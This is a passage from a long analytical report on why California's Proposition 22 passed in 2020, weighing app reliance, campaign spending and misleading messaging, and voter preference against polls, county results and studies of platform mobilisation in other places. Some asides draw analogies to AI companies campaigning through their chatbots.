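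If a quarter of voters were monthly users of Uber and Lyft, and most other voters opposed the measure, more than 84% of those users must have voted Yes for it to get 58.6%. In another poll, 55% of respondents said that they would be at least somewhat affected if Uber and Lyft left the state. If the same share of voters felt this way, and most other voters opposed the measure, it would have needed a Yes vote from at least about 66% of them.

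It also matters whether customers voted Yes because they relied on the apps or because of the in-app messages. If reliance was enough, regular riders would have voted Yes whether or not they had seen a pop-up. If the messages changed votes, support should have risen among customers after the messages began, and more among Uber's customers than Lyft's, because Uber was more insistent.

### Money and a misleading message

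In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, the argument against the measure appears beside the *Argument in Favor of Proposition 22*. The opponents who signed it, including an Uber driver and the head of the California Labor Federation, said that the companies had written themselves a "special exemption" to save money and used "deceptive wording" to make it look like an improvement for drivers. After the vote, Lorena Gonzalez, the legislator behind AB 5, wrote that the companies had spent their $200 million "lying about worker protections" (IVN, *After Gig Companies’ Proposition 22 Win, Labor Groups Vow Challenges*, 2020).

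The companies' money let them start advertising long before their opponents. By around the start of October, the Yes campaign had spent over $65 million on television, radio and digital advertising that year, according to the tracking service Advertising Analytics. Its television ads were already running in August, while the No campaign released its first one less than five weeks before election day. Evan, a driver who opposed the measure, told The Rideshare Guy that voters had heard hardly anything from the No side.

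The unions hoped to make up for this with personal contact. Mike Roth of the No campaign told Bloomberg Government that the unions would phone or text each of their 2.5 million California members six to eight times. If the measure passed only because nobody answered the Yes advertising, union members should have voted No at a much higher rate than their neighbours.

Opponents of Proposition 22 can't attribute its passage to money alone. In 2010, the utility PG&E spent $46 million on a California initiative meant to deter public power companies, and the initiative lost by a large margin. After the Proposition 22 vote, Harry Campbell of The Rideshare Guy argued that people should look at the No campaign's weak arguments "instead of blaming the $$".

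Paul Mitchell, vice president of the firm Political Data, gave a more specific explanation in the Los Angeles Times article *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way*: "The yes side co-opted the best message of the no side." The No campaign's best message was that drivers deserved better pay and protection. The Yes campaign answered that Proposition 22 would give drivers "historic new benefits", so someone who sympathised with drivers could feel comfortable voting Yes. In Mitchell's survey of people who had already returned their ballots, many Yes voters said they were helping drivers earn a livable wage.

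The companies' claim was true in that the benefits were new for contractors, but it was misleading because employees were entitled to more. The Yes campaign's rebuttal in the voter guide also promised an "earnings guarantee of at least $21 per hour". At California's 2021 minimum wage, the measure's formula reaches $21 only if a driver covers at least 14 miles in an hour of engaged time and the payment towards car expenses counts as earnings.

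Nicole Moore, an organiser with Rideshare Drivers United, encountered the confusion at least three times in the week or so after the election, when people congratulated her on the passage of the measure she had fought. She told the Los Angeles Times that voters, if asked, would have said that drivers deserved the minimum wage, "but that's not how the question was posed".

*A Landscaped Campaign* (Welch, 2023), a master's thesis in communication, explains how the Yes campaign's message could seem to come from drivers. In astroturfing, a company invents a grassroots group, perhaps with stock photographs of its supposed members, and journalists can expose the fraud. Welch calls the Yes campaign's method "landscaping" because the supporters were real, but the companies decided what to ask them and which answers to show, much as a gardener plans and trims living grass.

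The campaign's website invited drivers to share their stories and suggested questions for them to answer, such as what would happen if they "were forced to work set shifts or full time", or could no longer drive at all. None of the questions mentioned Proposition 22, but the site presented the answers as reasons why drivers supported it. Welch counted 486 testimonials before she stopped, and in all of them the writer assumed that either flexible hours or the service itself depended on the measure. Some writers were in serious difficulty, including one driver who had to work around dialysis appointments and another, aged 77, who wrote, "I have outlived my money." The site listed Uber, Lyft and the other companies last among the measure's supporters, under "Technology".

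In Welch's account, the companies first won over drivers by telling them they would lose their flexibility, then used the drivers to win over everyone else. Uber had reason to think this would work. It had paid two polling firms to survey likely voters nationwide, and 79% said they would be more likely to support Uber's plan for drivers if most drivers supported it (Markel and Strimple, 2020, *Findings from our recent survey of likely 2020 Voters and app-based Drivers*).

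Welch says the warning about flexibility was false, because nothing in the law requires employees to work set shifts. But the California Secretary of State told voters in the state's quick guide that drivers would have "less choice about when, where, and how much to work" if they became employees. An employer that has to pay drivers for waiting time has a reason to limit how many wait, even if the law doesn't require it to. The companies' suggestion that the whole service would disappear was harder to defend.

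Welch also studied what the campaign published rather than how voters reacted to it, and she infers its effect largely from the result and from the campaign's own account of its success. She also seems to be mistaken about the source of the claim that drivers preferred independence by 4 to 1. She attributes it to surveys that Uber commissioned, but KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained* identifies the source as a blog poll. The poll's results fit the ratio. According to a press release from Yes on 22, nearly three quarters of respondents preferred to be contractors and 17% preferred to be employees.

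If misleading ads won the vote, support should have grown as people saw more of them. Many Yes voters should also have believed that the measure gave drivers more than existing law did, and some should have changed their minds when they learned otherwise. If the campaign's spending won the vote without deception, we would still expect support to grow, but we would not expect the false beliefs.

### Voters who wanted what the measure offered

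Mark DiCamillo, who ran the main pre-election polls at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that undecided voters usually end up voting No on ballot measures because a No vote normally keeps things as they are. But with Proposition 22, keeping the status quo "was actually a yes vote". DiCamillo thought that this "made a big difference" and that most late deciders voted Yes.

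In DiCamillo's argument, the status quo is what people saw around them, but in law it was AB 5, and Proposition 22 was the change. Drivers were still contractors largely because the companies had not complied with AB 5, so the companies had partly created the situation that voters chose to keep. DiCamillo did not think voters' preference for the status quo was the only cause. He also said it was "impossible not to get exposed" to the Yes campaign's ads, which drowned out campaigns for other measures.

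Greg Ferenstein of Tech4America, a nonprofit, had expected the measure to fail because of the backlash against technology companies. He suggested that voters may have supported it because they feared that a No vote would have unpredictable consequences for companies, customers and drivers.

The Yes campaign gave a more flattering explanation. Its election-night statement, *Broad coalition of voters side with drivers*, said the measure had succeeded because it represented drivers' "best interests and preferences". In a later eight-page report on its victory, which the Los Angeles Times described, the campaign credited its emphasis on freedom and flexibility, its decision to make drivers "the focus and face" of the campaign, and a "transcendent coalition" that included the state NAACP and the Hispanic, Black and Asian American chambers of commerce. It also said that more than 120,000 drivers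 had signed up as supporters. Welch used the same report as evidence for her own argument, since both sides agree that drivers' voices persuaded people, though they disagree about whether those voices fairly represented what drivers wanted.

The campaign relied on several surveys for its claims about drivers:

- The Rideshare Guy apparently paid for its own polls. In the one from October 2020, 60.2% of California drivers supported Proposition 22 and 23.6% opposed it, according to Yes on 22.
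- The Edelman survey, with its 72% in favour, covered 718 California drivers in May and June 2020. The summary by Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, names no sponsor. Nor does Edelman Intelligence's *About the Survey*, which gives the aim as bringing "to life the voice of the driver".
- Uber paid for the survey that Markel and Strimple reported. It covered 1,002 Uber drivers across the United States, not only in California, and 69% preferred to be contractors.
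- Stride Health, a start-up that helps people find health insurance, released its own poll in the last weeks of the campaign. In it, 62% of drivers planned to vote Yes and 14% were opposed, according to Yes on 22's *62% of California Rideshare and Delivery Drivers Plan to Vote “Yes*. The company may have had an interest in the result, because the measure gave drivers money for health insurance.

The Yes campaign sometimes overstated what these numbers showed. In October it announced that drivers now preferred independence by 6 to 1, which it called a significant increase. But the share who wanted to be contractors was 69%, slightly below the "nearly three quarters" in the earlier poll. The ratio rose because fewer drivers chose employment and more chose neither.

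Some of the survey questions also made employment sound worse than it had to be. Markel and Strimple reported that 70% of drivers would not want to continue if they became employees, but the question specified full-time hours, a set schedule and a boss. In the same survey, 84% wished they could keep their flexibility and have more benefits. Opponents preferred a UC Santa Cruz survey of San Francisco's app workers. Its lead researcher, Chris Benner, said the workers valued fair pay and employment protections as much as flexibility.

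Reporters' interviews were consistent with the companies' surveys. Every driver an NPR reporter spoke to in San Francisco wanted to remain a contractor, and most of those the Associated Press interviewed at Los Angeles airport supported the measure. Yes on 22's *Independent Surveys Show Groundswell of Support Among Drivers for Prop 22* collected these reports. The campaign had an interest in collecting them, but it had not paid for them. Despite the flaws in the surveys, most California drivers probably supported Proposition 22, given the choice they believed they faced.

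Drivers could not have decided the result by themselves. The campaign put their number at about one million, and nearly 17 million people voted on the measure. The measure would still have passed if a million of the Yes voters had voted No. Drivers' wishes can explain the result only if other voters cared about those wishes. Uber (2021) made that claim six months after the vote, calling drivers' stated wish for flexibility and benefits "a big reason" for the victory.

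Lane Kasselman, a former head of communications at Uber, thought that people who had done gig work voted differently from people who only used the services. He told the Los Angeles Times that the first group "absolutely do not want the restrictions that come with employment", while wealthier people who would never do the work want drivers to have the same rights as they do. If he was right, some of the apps' best customers voted No, whereas platform power predicts that they would vote Yes.

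### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can overlap. Culpepper and Thelen write that platform companies get what they want "because the public wants it too", so a satisfied Uber rider who voted Yes fits both their theory and the Yes campaign's account. People who never used the apps are more informative because they had no convenience of their own to protect. If they supported the measure as strongly as regular riders did, reliance on the apps probably did not decide the vote. Yes voters who knew that employees would get more benefits are evidence against the opponents' explanation.

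| Explanation | Who should have voted Yes | Where Yes should have been strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the apps | Regular customers, more than similar people who rarely used the apps | Cities where the apps had the most customers |
| Money and a misleading message | People who saw many Yes ads and thought the measure improved on drivers' existing legal rights | Areas with heavy Yes advertising and little No campaigning |
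| Voters wanted what it offered | People who understood the measure and preferred contractor status or feared change, whether or not they used the apps | Areas with many current or former gig workers, or with little support for labour regulation, including places the apps barely served |

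## What the polls, the map and campaign research say about the cause

### What the polls found

DiCamillo's team at Berkeley polled likely voters on Proposition 22 twice. In mid-September 2020, 39% said they would vote Yes, 36% said No and 25% were undecided (DiCamillo, 2020, *Tabulations from a Mid-September 2020 Survey of California Likely Voters*). Between 16 and 21 October, 46% said Yes, 42% said No and 12% were undecided (DiCamillo, 2020, *Tabulations from a Late October 2020 Survey of California Likely Voters*). On 3 November, the measure received 58.6% of the vote.

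Among voters who had made up their minds, Yes had 52.0% in the September poll and 52.3% (46 out of every 88) in October. This share hardly changed even though Uber started showing its pop-up to riders between the two polls and the Yes campaign was advertising heavily. The No campaign started its own television advertising at about the same time, so the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out.

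Redfield and Wilton, SurveyUSA and Ipsos also polled on the measure. The Ipsos figures come from *Majority of Californians approve of Governor Newsom's handling of COVID-19, wildfires* (2020), an online survey of 1,400 adults.

| Pollster | Dates in 2020 | Yes (%) | No (%) | Undecided (%) | Yes among the decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redfield and Wilton | 9 August | 41 | 26 | 34 | 61 |
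| Berkeley | 9–15 September | 39 | 36 | 25 | 52 |
| Redfield and Wilton | 19–21 September | 53 | 27 | 20 | 66 |
| SurveyUSA | 26–28 September | 45 | 31 | 25 | 59 |
| Ipsos | 7–15 October | 62 | 23 | 15 | 73 |
| Berkeley | 16–21 October | 46 | 42 | 12 | 52 |
| Redfield and Wilton | 27–30 October | 62 | 28 | 9 | 69 |

Yes led in every poll. The Los Angeles Times wrote after the election that the measure had been "in trouble" six weeks earlier, and that the companies had turned the campaign in their favour. That account depends on the Berkeley polls. A Redfield and Wilton poll on 9 August already showed Yes 15 points ahead, the day before a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers and about two months before Uber's in-app pop-up. The in-app messages may therefore have added to the lead, but they can't have created it.

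The Ipsos poll probably greatly overstated support for Proposition 22. It asked about "classifying app-based, rideshare drivers as independent contractors" and didn't mention benefits. It also overstated support for a tax on business property by about 17 points and for affirmative action by about 15, so its respondents seem to have approved proposals readily. The Berkeley tables use the official title, which also appeared on the ballot and said that the measure exempted companies from providing benefits.

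### Why the last Berkeley poll was so far off

DiCamillo says most late deciders voted Yes because a Yes vote kept things as they were. When the October poll came out, he told KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, that voters were "deciding on these propositions late".

Late deciders can't account for the whole gap. Even if every undecided voter in Berkeley's October poll had voted Yes, the measure would have got only 58%. Some of them presumably didn't vote on it, since about 4.5% of those who cast a ballot left this question blank. With blanks included, No votes made up about 39.5% of all ballots, less than the 42% of poll respondents who had said they would vote No. Either some opponents switched, or the poll had included too many of them.

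Undecided voters were also not obviously promising for the companies. Nearly six in ten were Democrats, and Democrats who had decided opposed the measure by 52 to 34. Uber later claimed that 47% of Democrats voted Yes. To reach that share from the October poll's numbers, almost every undecided Democrat would have had to vote Yes.

The same poll asked about three other measures, so we can check for a general error. The results below are the certified counts from the California Secretary of State (2020).

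| Measure | Yes among the decided, October poll (%) | Yes in the election (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, higher taxes on business property | 53.8 | 48.0 | −5.8 |
| 16, affirmative action | 43.7 | 42.8 | −0.9 |
| 21, rent control | 43.5 | 40.1 | −3.4 |
| 22, app-based drivers | 52.3 | 58.6 | +6.3 |

All four results were more conservative than the poll. Its average error on the three measures other than Proposition 22 was 3.4 points. If it was wrong by that much on Proposition 22 too, Yes already had nearly 56% of decided voters in October and gained about three points in the last two weeks.

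But DiCamillo's explanation predicts the same pattern. If undecided voters prefer to leave things alone, they vote No on taxes, affirmative action and rent control, and Yes on Proposition 22. A different poll gives some reason to suspect the samples. *California Issues Poll* (Grose, Romero and colleagues, 2020) found that 28% of registered voters supported Donald Trump in the last week of October. ABC News' *California Exit Poll* found that 34% of men and 35% of women voted for him. Grose and DiCamillo both drew their samples from Political Data's voter lists, so both may have reached too few conservatives. However, Grose's team interviewed registered voters, some of whom won't have voted.

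A real late swing is also possible. Berkeley finished its interviews on 21 October. The next day the Court of Appeal upheld the order to reclassify drivers, which made the companies' warnings about losing the service more believable. But Redfield and Wilton, who polled after the ruling, found Yes only three points higher among decided voters than in September. Some voters probably moved towards Yes late in the campaign, but the evidence for a large swing is weak.

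### Who moved during the campaign

The Berkeley polls are more useful for comparing groups of voters because the same pollster asked about the measure in the same way both times.

| Group | September, Yes–No (%) | October, Yes–No (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53–29 | 71–21 |
| Democrats | 31–42 | 34–52 |
| No party preference | 39–33 | 44–45 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 36–40 | 36–55 |
| Aged 75 and over | 41–32 | 61–30 |
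| Union households | 32–44 | 40–51 |
| Other households | 41–34 | 47–41 |

Support for Proposition 22 rose by 20 points among the oldest voters, while among voters under 30 support did not rise and opposition rose by 15 points. Young adults use ride-hailing far more than people over 75, so support should have held up best among the young if reliance on the apps had been the main influence, or if the in-app messages had persuaded large numbers of customers. Each poll interviewed only several hundred people in these age groups, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

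This is evidence that the apps weren't the main cause, though they may have had some effect. Young Californians are more liberal than older ones, and young people who took an Uber every week may still have supported the measure more than those who never did. Young adults are also heavy users of chatbots, so an AI company couldn't assume that its most frequent users would vote with it.

The Los Angeles Times reported that earlier polling had shown no pronounced partisan divide, but in October Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to support the measure. Voters also divided according to their views on the tax on business property. People who opposed the tax supported Proposition 22 by 66 to 28, and people who supported the tax opposed Proposition 22 by 59 to 32. This fits the idea that many voters chose Yes or No based on views on regulation they already held.

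Union households are relevant to the argument about money because union members should have heard the No side's case even if nobody else did. In September, Yes had 42% of decided voters in union households and 55% in other households. By October the gap had narrowed slightly, to 44% and 53%. DiCamillo was surprised that only 51% of voters in union households planned to vote No. The No campaign may have contacted some of them after the poll, and union households include people who aren't members. Still, hearing from the No campaign doesn't seem to have made much difference.

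### Where the measure won

Proposition 22 won in 50 of California's 58 counties. Its best results were in rural northern counties such as Sutter (70.3%), Shasta (70.1%) and Glenn (69.7%). It got 55.3% in Los Angeles County and lost in San Francisco, where 59.5% voted No. Four of the nine Bay Area counties rejected it: San Francisco, Alameda, Marin and San Mateo. The Los Angeles Times reported five before all the votes were counted, but Sonoma finished at 50.2% Yes.

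At first sight, this is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if reliance on the apps explained the vote. Uber and Lyft have their headquarters and many customers in San Francisco, while Shasta and Glenn are far from their main markets. The pattern within Los Angeles also fits this explanation poorly. Affluent liberal neighbourhoods from Santa Monica to South Pasadena voted No, although their residents could easily afford the apps. Inglewood, Compton and East Los Angeles voted Yes, as did conservative parts of Beverly Hills.

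Five southern counties where the apps had plenty of customers (Los Angeles, Orange, San Diego, Riverside and San Bernardino) supplied 64% of the statewide margin. Rural counties did not decide the election. Shasta and Glenn together supplied a little over 1% of the margin.

The county results also follow ordinary politics closely. Proposition 18, which was on the same ballot and had nothing to do with apps or drivers, would have let some 17-year-olds vote in primaries. Only six counties approved it, and all of them except Los Angeles rejected Proposition 22.

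A fairer test is to compare counties with similar politics, such as the thirteen where between 35% and 43% of voters supported Proposition 18. Proposition 22 received an average of 63% in the eight of these counties that cast more than 200,000 votes on it, and 58% in the five smaller ones, which include Imperial, Mono and Nevada. If people in the larger counties used the apps more, reliance on the apps would produce this difference. The comparison is rough because large and small counties differ in many other ways, but it weakens the evidence against reliance that the rural results seemed to provide.

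Bay Area voters had their own reasons for voting No. Proposition 18 got almost exactly the same support in San Mateo and Los Angeles counties, about 52%, but support for Proposition 22 was nearly six points lower in San Mateo than in Los Angeles. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told the Los Angeles Times that voters in San Francisco treated the measure as a referendum on technology companies, which many of them blamed for the city's problems. The measure did well in the Marina and SoMa, where many technology workers live, and lost in the Mission, a Latino district that those workers' money has gentrified. Carlos Ramos, a Lyft driver who organised against the measure, gave more credit to local campaigning and outspoken Bay Area politicians.

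Lane Kasselman's idea that well-off customers voted No and gig workers voted Yes fits how Los Angeles neighbourhoods voted quite well, but it doesn't fit the statewide poll. In October, 48% of decided voters with household incomes below $20,000 supported Yes, compared with 52% of those with incomes above $200,000. Income is only a crude guide to who has driven for Uber, but if Kasselman was right, Yes should have had more support in the poorer group.

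Even perfect county data couldn't settle the question, because they don't show which residents voted Yes. Almost 173,000 San Franciscans did, and the county's total would be the same whether they were the city's most frequent riders or people who never used the apps.

Unions had a bad year at the ballot box. A commentary in CalMatters (2020) noted that California's voters also heavily rejected a union-backed measure on dialysis clinics, and suggested there was a limit to how far left they would go. Such a limit could help explain why Proposition 22 passed, but the clinics had also spent heavily, so the dialysis vote fits the argument about money equally well.

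### What Yes voters thought they were doing

The best evidence on voters' motives is Paul Mitchell's survey of people who had already voted by mail, which had 23,500 respondents according to the Los Angeles Times. Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions* reports that the survey asked voters to choose between two descriptions of their vote on Proposition 22. Among Yes voters, 53% said they were ensuring that businesses like Uber, Lyft and DoorDash could continue, 40% said they were ensuring drivers could earn livable wages, and 7% didn't know. Among No voters, 78% chose livable wages and 13% chose the businesses.

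If the 40% figure holds for all Yes voters, almost four million people voted Yes for the sake of drivers' pay. The measure would have failed if about 1.5 million Yes voters had switched to No. So if knowing more about existing law would have led a little over a third of those four million to vote No, the misleading claims about pay decided the election.

The survey can't show whether they would have, because it had no question about what voters believed employees were entitled to. Some voters who chose "livable wages" may have wrongly thought that Proposition 22 paid drivers more than the law already required, but others may have understood the law and thought that many drivers would lose their work if the measure failed. The early voters also leaned left, and Yes led among them by only 52 to 48. Conservatives who voted later may have cared less about drivers' wages, in which case the true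 figure is below 40%.

The answer that 53% of Yes voters chose is just as ambiguous, because they may have relied on the apps, believed the companies' threat to shut down, or disliked the idea of the state putting companies out of business.

The survey asked a similar question about rent control, and 36% of those who voted against expanding it said they were supporting renters. Capitol Weekly attributed this to the No campaign's advertising, which argued that rent control would make affordable housing harder to find. So landlords' allies had also won over people who sympathised with renters, even though they had no app to campaign through. This suggests that the Yes campaign's success with the language of fair pay was an ordinary result of political advertising.

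Voters had also received accurate information. Besides the unflattering ballot title, the California Secretary of State wrote in a quick guide that under a Yes vote drivers "would not get standard benefits and protections that businesses must provide employees". Voters may not have read the guide, or may have trusted the ads more.

If many voters had been deceived, some should have regretted their vote later. *California App Drivers Seem Happy that Proposition 22 Passed*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, quotes a Washington Post report that some Californians had "buyer's remorse" because they had thought they were giving drivers new benefits. The report doesn't show how common this was. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2022), the companies' coalition, claimed that 59% of Democrats and 65% of voters with no party preference still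 supported the measure. The coalition had an interest in that result, and people who never learned that they were misled won't report regret, but the known evidence of regret is anecdotal.

### Research on other ballot campaigns

Political scientists long doubted that campaign spending could win a Yes vote. In older studies, spending against a measure seemed to reduce its support, but spending in favour seemed to do little. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser argued in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) that these results were misleading because backers spend most when they expect to lose, so expensive Yes campaigns are often for unpopular measures.

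A re-examination of California measures from 1976 to 2004 used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in spending that are unrelated to a measure's popularity. With that correction, spending on initiatives had a strong effect for both sides. *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann, 2006) compared parts of California that saw different amounts of advertising about the same measures, and found that advertising for a measure was at least as effective as advertising against it.

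An experiment gives better evidence because chance alone decides who receives the campaign's messages. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015), Rogers and Middleton worked with a political committee that was mailing Oregon voters its recommendations on the state's 2008 ballot measures. They randomly chose which precincts would get the mail, then compared the official results. The experiment involved about 18% of Oregon's households. The mail changed how people voted, both for and against measures, without noticeably changing turnout. Rogers and Middleton estimated that two initiatives would have passed if the committee hadn't campaigned against them.

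*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments. Its best estimate was that mail, calls, visits and advertising had no effect on whether people chose a Democrat or a Republican. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests, where the ballot shows no party label to guide them. When a campaign contacted voters months ahead, any effect had usually faded by election day.

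Together these studies make it likely that the Yes campaign's spending won it votes, especially since it far outspent its opponents. They don't show that the spending was what put the measure 8.6 points above 50%. Expensive Yes campaigns have lost badly, and Proposition 22 seems to have started with a lead. The growing gap between Republicans and Democrats in the Berkeley polls also suggests that by October many voters knew which side their party was on, which would have made them harder to persuade.

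Voters would be easier to persuade on superintelligence if the parties hadn't taken clear sides. That would help any campaign that could afford to repeat its message until election day, as the AI companies could. But none of these experiments tested a message that a company sent to its own customers through a product they were using, so they don't measure how much a chatbot's maker would gain from doing so.

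### What would settle the question

Ballots are secret, so nobody can match a person's Uber account to their vote. But Uber could have surveyed customers about their vote after the election and used its ride records to compare frequent riders with people of the same age, party and neighbourhood who rarely rode. An outside pollster could have asked the same questions but would have had to rely on people's memories of how often they used the app.

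To measure the effect of the messages, a company would need to withhold them from some customers at random. It could leave out randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results, as Rogers and Middleton did. Or it could leave out individual customers and ask both groups how they voted. Reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points would take roughly 10,000 replies from each group, which is a lot for an academic survey but not for a company with Uber's customer list.

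Technology companies routinely test changes to their apps by showing them to a random share of users. Uber may well have tested the wording of its pop-ups this way, though it would have learned little about votes if it counted only taps on a button. None of the companies appears to have published such an experiment. An AI company could run one during a campaign on superintelligence and use the results to choose its next message, without sharing them with its opponents or the public.

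## How other platform campaigns ended

We can't tell from the Proposition 22 vote alone how much the campaign's budget and pop-ups affected the result. But Uber, Lyft and other platform companies have fought many other political campaigns, often with their users' help, and the results are mixed. The more often these campaigns failed, the less confident AI companies can be of succeeding with a similar one, and the more the particular circumstances of California in 2020 matter.

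### What happened where Uber mobilised its riders

*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) provides the first systematic evidence on whether user mobilisation works. The study covers US states between 2012 and 2019, when Uber and Lyft were pressing state legislatures to legalise ride-hailing. Taxi drivers wanted cities to ban it, and between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities enacted 130 bans, which a state law could override.

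Uber ran all the campaigns in the study. It sent riders an in-app message linking to an online petition, which passed their support on to state legislators.

Wen and colleagues treated each state in each year as one observation, which gave them 400. The companies had called on users to petition the state government in about a tenth of these. The researchers recorded whether the state had a law allowing ride-hailing and how strictly it protected passengers. For strictness, they counted how many of four rules the state had: more insurance than the companies had agreed with insurers, fingerprint checks on drivers, an extra licence for drivers, and yearly vehicle inspections by a third party. The companies opposed all four because they cost money or made it harder to recruit drivers.

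Comparing states directly would be misleading, because Uber chose where to mobilise its riders. If it did so mostly where legislators were already hostile, their hostility could explain the strict rules. Wen and colleagues therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that predicted Uber's campaigns but did not itself influence ride-hailing laws. They chose protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb grew at the same time as Uber, in the same large cities, and had similar trouble with regulators, but its hosts were protesting about different bills before different committees. The researchers used these protests to predict how likely Uber was to mobilise riders in each state and year. They then added the prediction's errors to their main calculation, as a stand-in for Uber's unmeasured reasons for choosing a state.

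States where the companies mobilised users were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing in a given year as otherwise similar states. But once ride-hailing was legal, these states also scored over 75% higher for strictness. The average score was only 0.83 out of four, so the difference was less than one extra rule. By contrast, an increase of one standard deviation in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists was associated with both an almost 50% higher chance of legalisation and 20% less strictness.

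The method assumes that Airbnb protests have no other connection with ride-hailing laws, which is doubtful. A legislature that distrusted app companies in general could have provoked the Airbnb protests and also passed strict rules for Uber. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the two industries' results may be linked, and they make no causal claims.

The number of people who signed a petition had no detectable effect on either outcome. This casts some doubt on the idea that a company with more users has more power. However, the researchers had to take their counts from archived web pages and news reports that often gave only round numbers, so they could have missed a real effect.

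Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then became much rarer, but it kept hiring lobbyists. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber may have learned the disadvantages of mobilising its users. But many states had legalised ride-hailing by then, so Uber had fewer laws left to fight for.

### Why the rules also became stricter

Wen and colleagues tested four possible explanations. One is that a mass petition reminds politicians that voters are watching, and voters want rides to be safe as well as legal. If so, the effect should be larger where politicians have more reason to fear losing their seats. Mobilisation was more strongly linked with both legalisation and strict rules in states where the two parties held similar numbers of seats, although the result for strict rules is statistically borderline. The effect of lobbying did not depend on party competition.

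Mobilising riders did less for legalisation, and was associated with stricter rules, where the press had reported more assaults, harassment and crashes involving Uber and Lyft in the previous year. Wen and colleagues think the campaigns themselves attract this kind of coverage. But their test used the previous year's stories, so it shows only that campaigns went worse for the companies where safety was already in the news.

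Bargaining seems a poor explanation for the link between mobilisation and strict rules. Companies in a weak position might have accepted such rules in order to become legal, but the link also held for rules that states adopted after legalisation, when the companies no longer needed to make that trade.

The last test concerned riders' ability to edit the company's message. In 54% of cases, Uber let them customise the text before it went to legislators, so a rider could support Uber and also complain about a frightening driver. Mobilisation was associated with stricter rules only when riders could edit the text, but with legalisation whether or not they could. Wen and colleagues call this users "going rogue", though they had no access to the messages and don't know what riders wrote. The two estimates for strictness are also imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to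 chance.

Legislators could respond to a petition by legalising the service and adding rules that the company didn't want, but California's voters could only accept or reject the companies' own text. This may help explain why the companies got so much of what they wanted in 2020. The study can't confirm this, because its coverage ends the year before the vote and leaves out the dispute over drivers' employment status.

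If AI companies mobilised chatbot users against a bill and the pattern held, legislators would keep chatbots legal but add protections for users. The companies could avoid that risk by writing their own initiative.

### Defending a service that people already used

Uber's most famous success in mobilising users was in New York. In July 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill to limit the growth of large ride-hailing companies to about 1% a year while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars and invited riders to email the mayor and the City Council. It also reportedly spent about $3 million on advertising. Within a week the city had dropped the cap and kept only the study.

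New York politicians backed down in 2015 when Uber's customers objected, which fits the theory of platform power well, but Uber's victory lasted three years. By August 2018 the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and the council froze most new licences for a year despite another campaign by Uber.

Airbnb won a popular vote in San Francisco in November 2015, when about 55% of voters rejected Proposition F. The measure would have limited short-term rentals of a home to 75 nights a year and made it easier for neighbours to sue hosts who broke the rules. Airbnb spent over $8 million, while the measure's supporters had less than $1 million. The company also contacted its hosts and guests in the city and recruited hosts as campaigners.

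Airbnb won even though it had annoyed many residents with posters suggesting how the city could spend the hotel taxes Airbnb collected, such as by keeping libraries open later. It apologised and took the posters down. This win did not last either. In 2016 the city's Board of Supervisors passed a law to stop Airbnb from listing unregistered hosts. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017, and its listings in the city fell by about half when the settlement took effect.

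The closest match to Proposition 22 is Proposition 1 in Austin, Texas, which Uber and Lyft lost. In December 2015 the city council required ride-hailing drivers to have fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft gathered signatures for a measure to replace the council's rules with ones they preferred. They spent over $8 million, inundated residents with mail, calls and text messages, and said they would leave if they lost. Their opponents had a tiny fraction of that money. In May 2016, 56% of voters rejected the measure, and two days later both companies stopped operating in Austin.

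A company-written measure, a popular service, a huge advantage in money and a believable threat to leave were not enough in Austin. One plausible reason the same companies did so much better four years later is that Austin riders who voted for them were giving up a safeguard of their own, fingerprint checks on drivers, whereas the employment rights at stake in California protected drivers. This fits Wen and colleagues' view that mobilisation works when the company and its users want the same thing. Turnout may have mattered too. Only about 17% of Austin's registered voters took part, compared with 81% in California in 2020, and people who vote in a local election in May probably follow city politics more closely than most riders do. Many Austin residents also complained about the number of messages they received, though nobody measured how many votes the companies lost as a result.

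Uber and Lyft eventually got what they wanted. In May 2017 Texas passed a law that barred its cities from regulating ride-hailing, and both companies returned to Austin.

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million users in the United States, tried to mobilise them on a much larger scale. In March 2024 Congress was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok showed many users a full-screen message that warned of a shutdown, asked for their postcode and gave them a button to call their representative. Thousands called, including many children. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, the full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later, and President Biden signed it in April.

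Wen and colleagues quote a BBC report that TikTok's mobilisation of its users appeared to be backfiring because some callers did not clearly know whom they were calling or why. Some members of Congress also took the flood of calls as proof of the influence they feared a Chinese-owned app could have. TikTok's users were clearly attached to the app, but legislators who saw it as a national security threat were willing to disappoint them. Voters might not have been willing to do so, since polls showed public support for a ban falling at the time. The law had less effect than its supporters wanted, because President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

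TikTok's campaign is perhaps the most similar of these to a fight over superintelligence, because its opponents feared the product itself. An AI company that used its chatbot to fill legislators' phone lines could give them the same reason to regulate it.

### Asking voters for something new

The worst defeat of a well-funded technology campaign in California came in 2022, when Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting, got about 18% of the vote. DraftKings, FanDuel and other gambling companies spent $169 million on the campaign, about four-fifths of what the app companies had raised for Proposition 22.

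DraftKings and FanDuel already ran fantasy sports contests in California, in which customers pay to pick imaginary teams. But they couldn't take ordinary bets on games there, so few Californians stood to lose anything if the measure failed.

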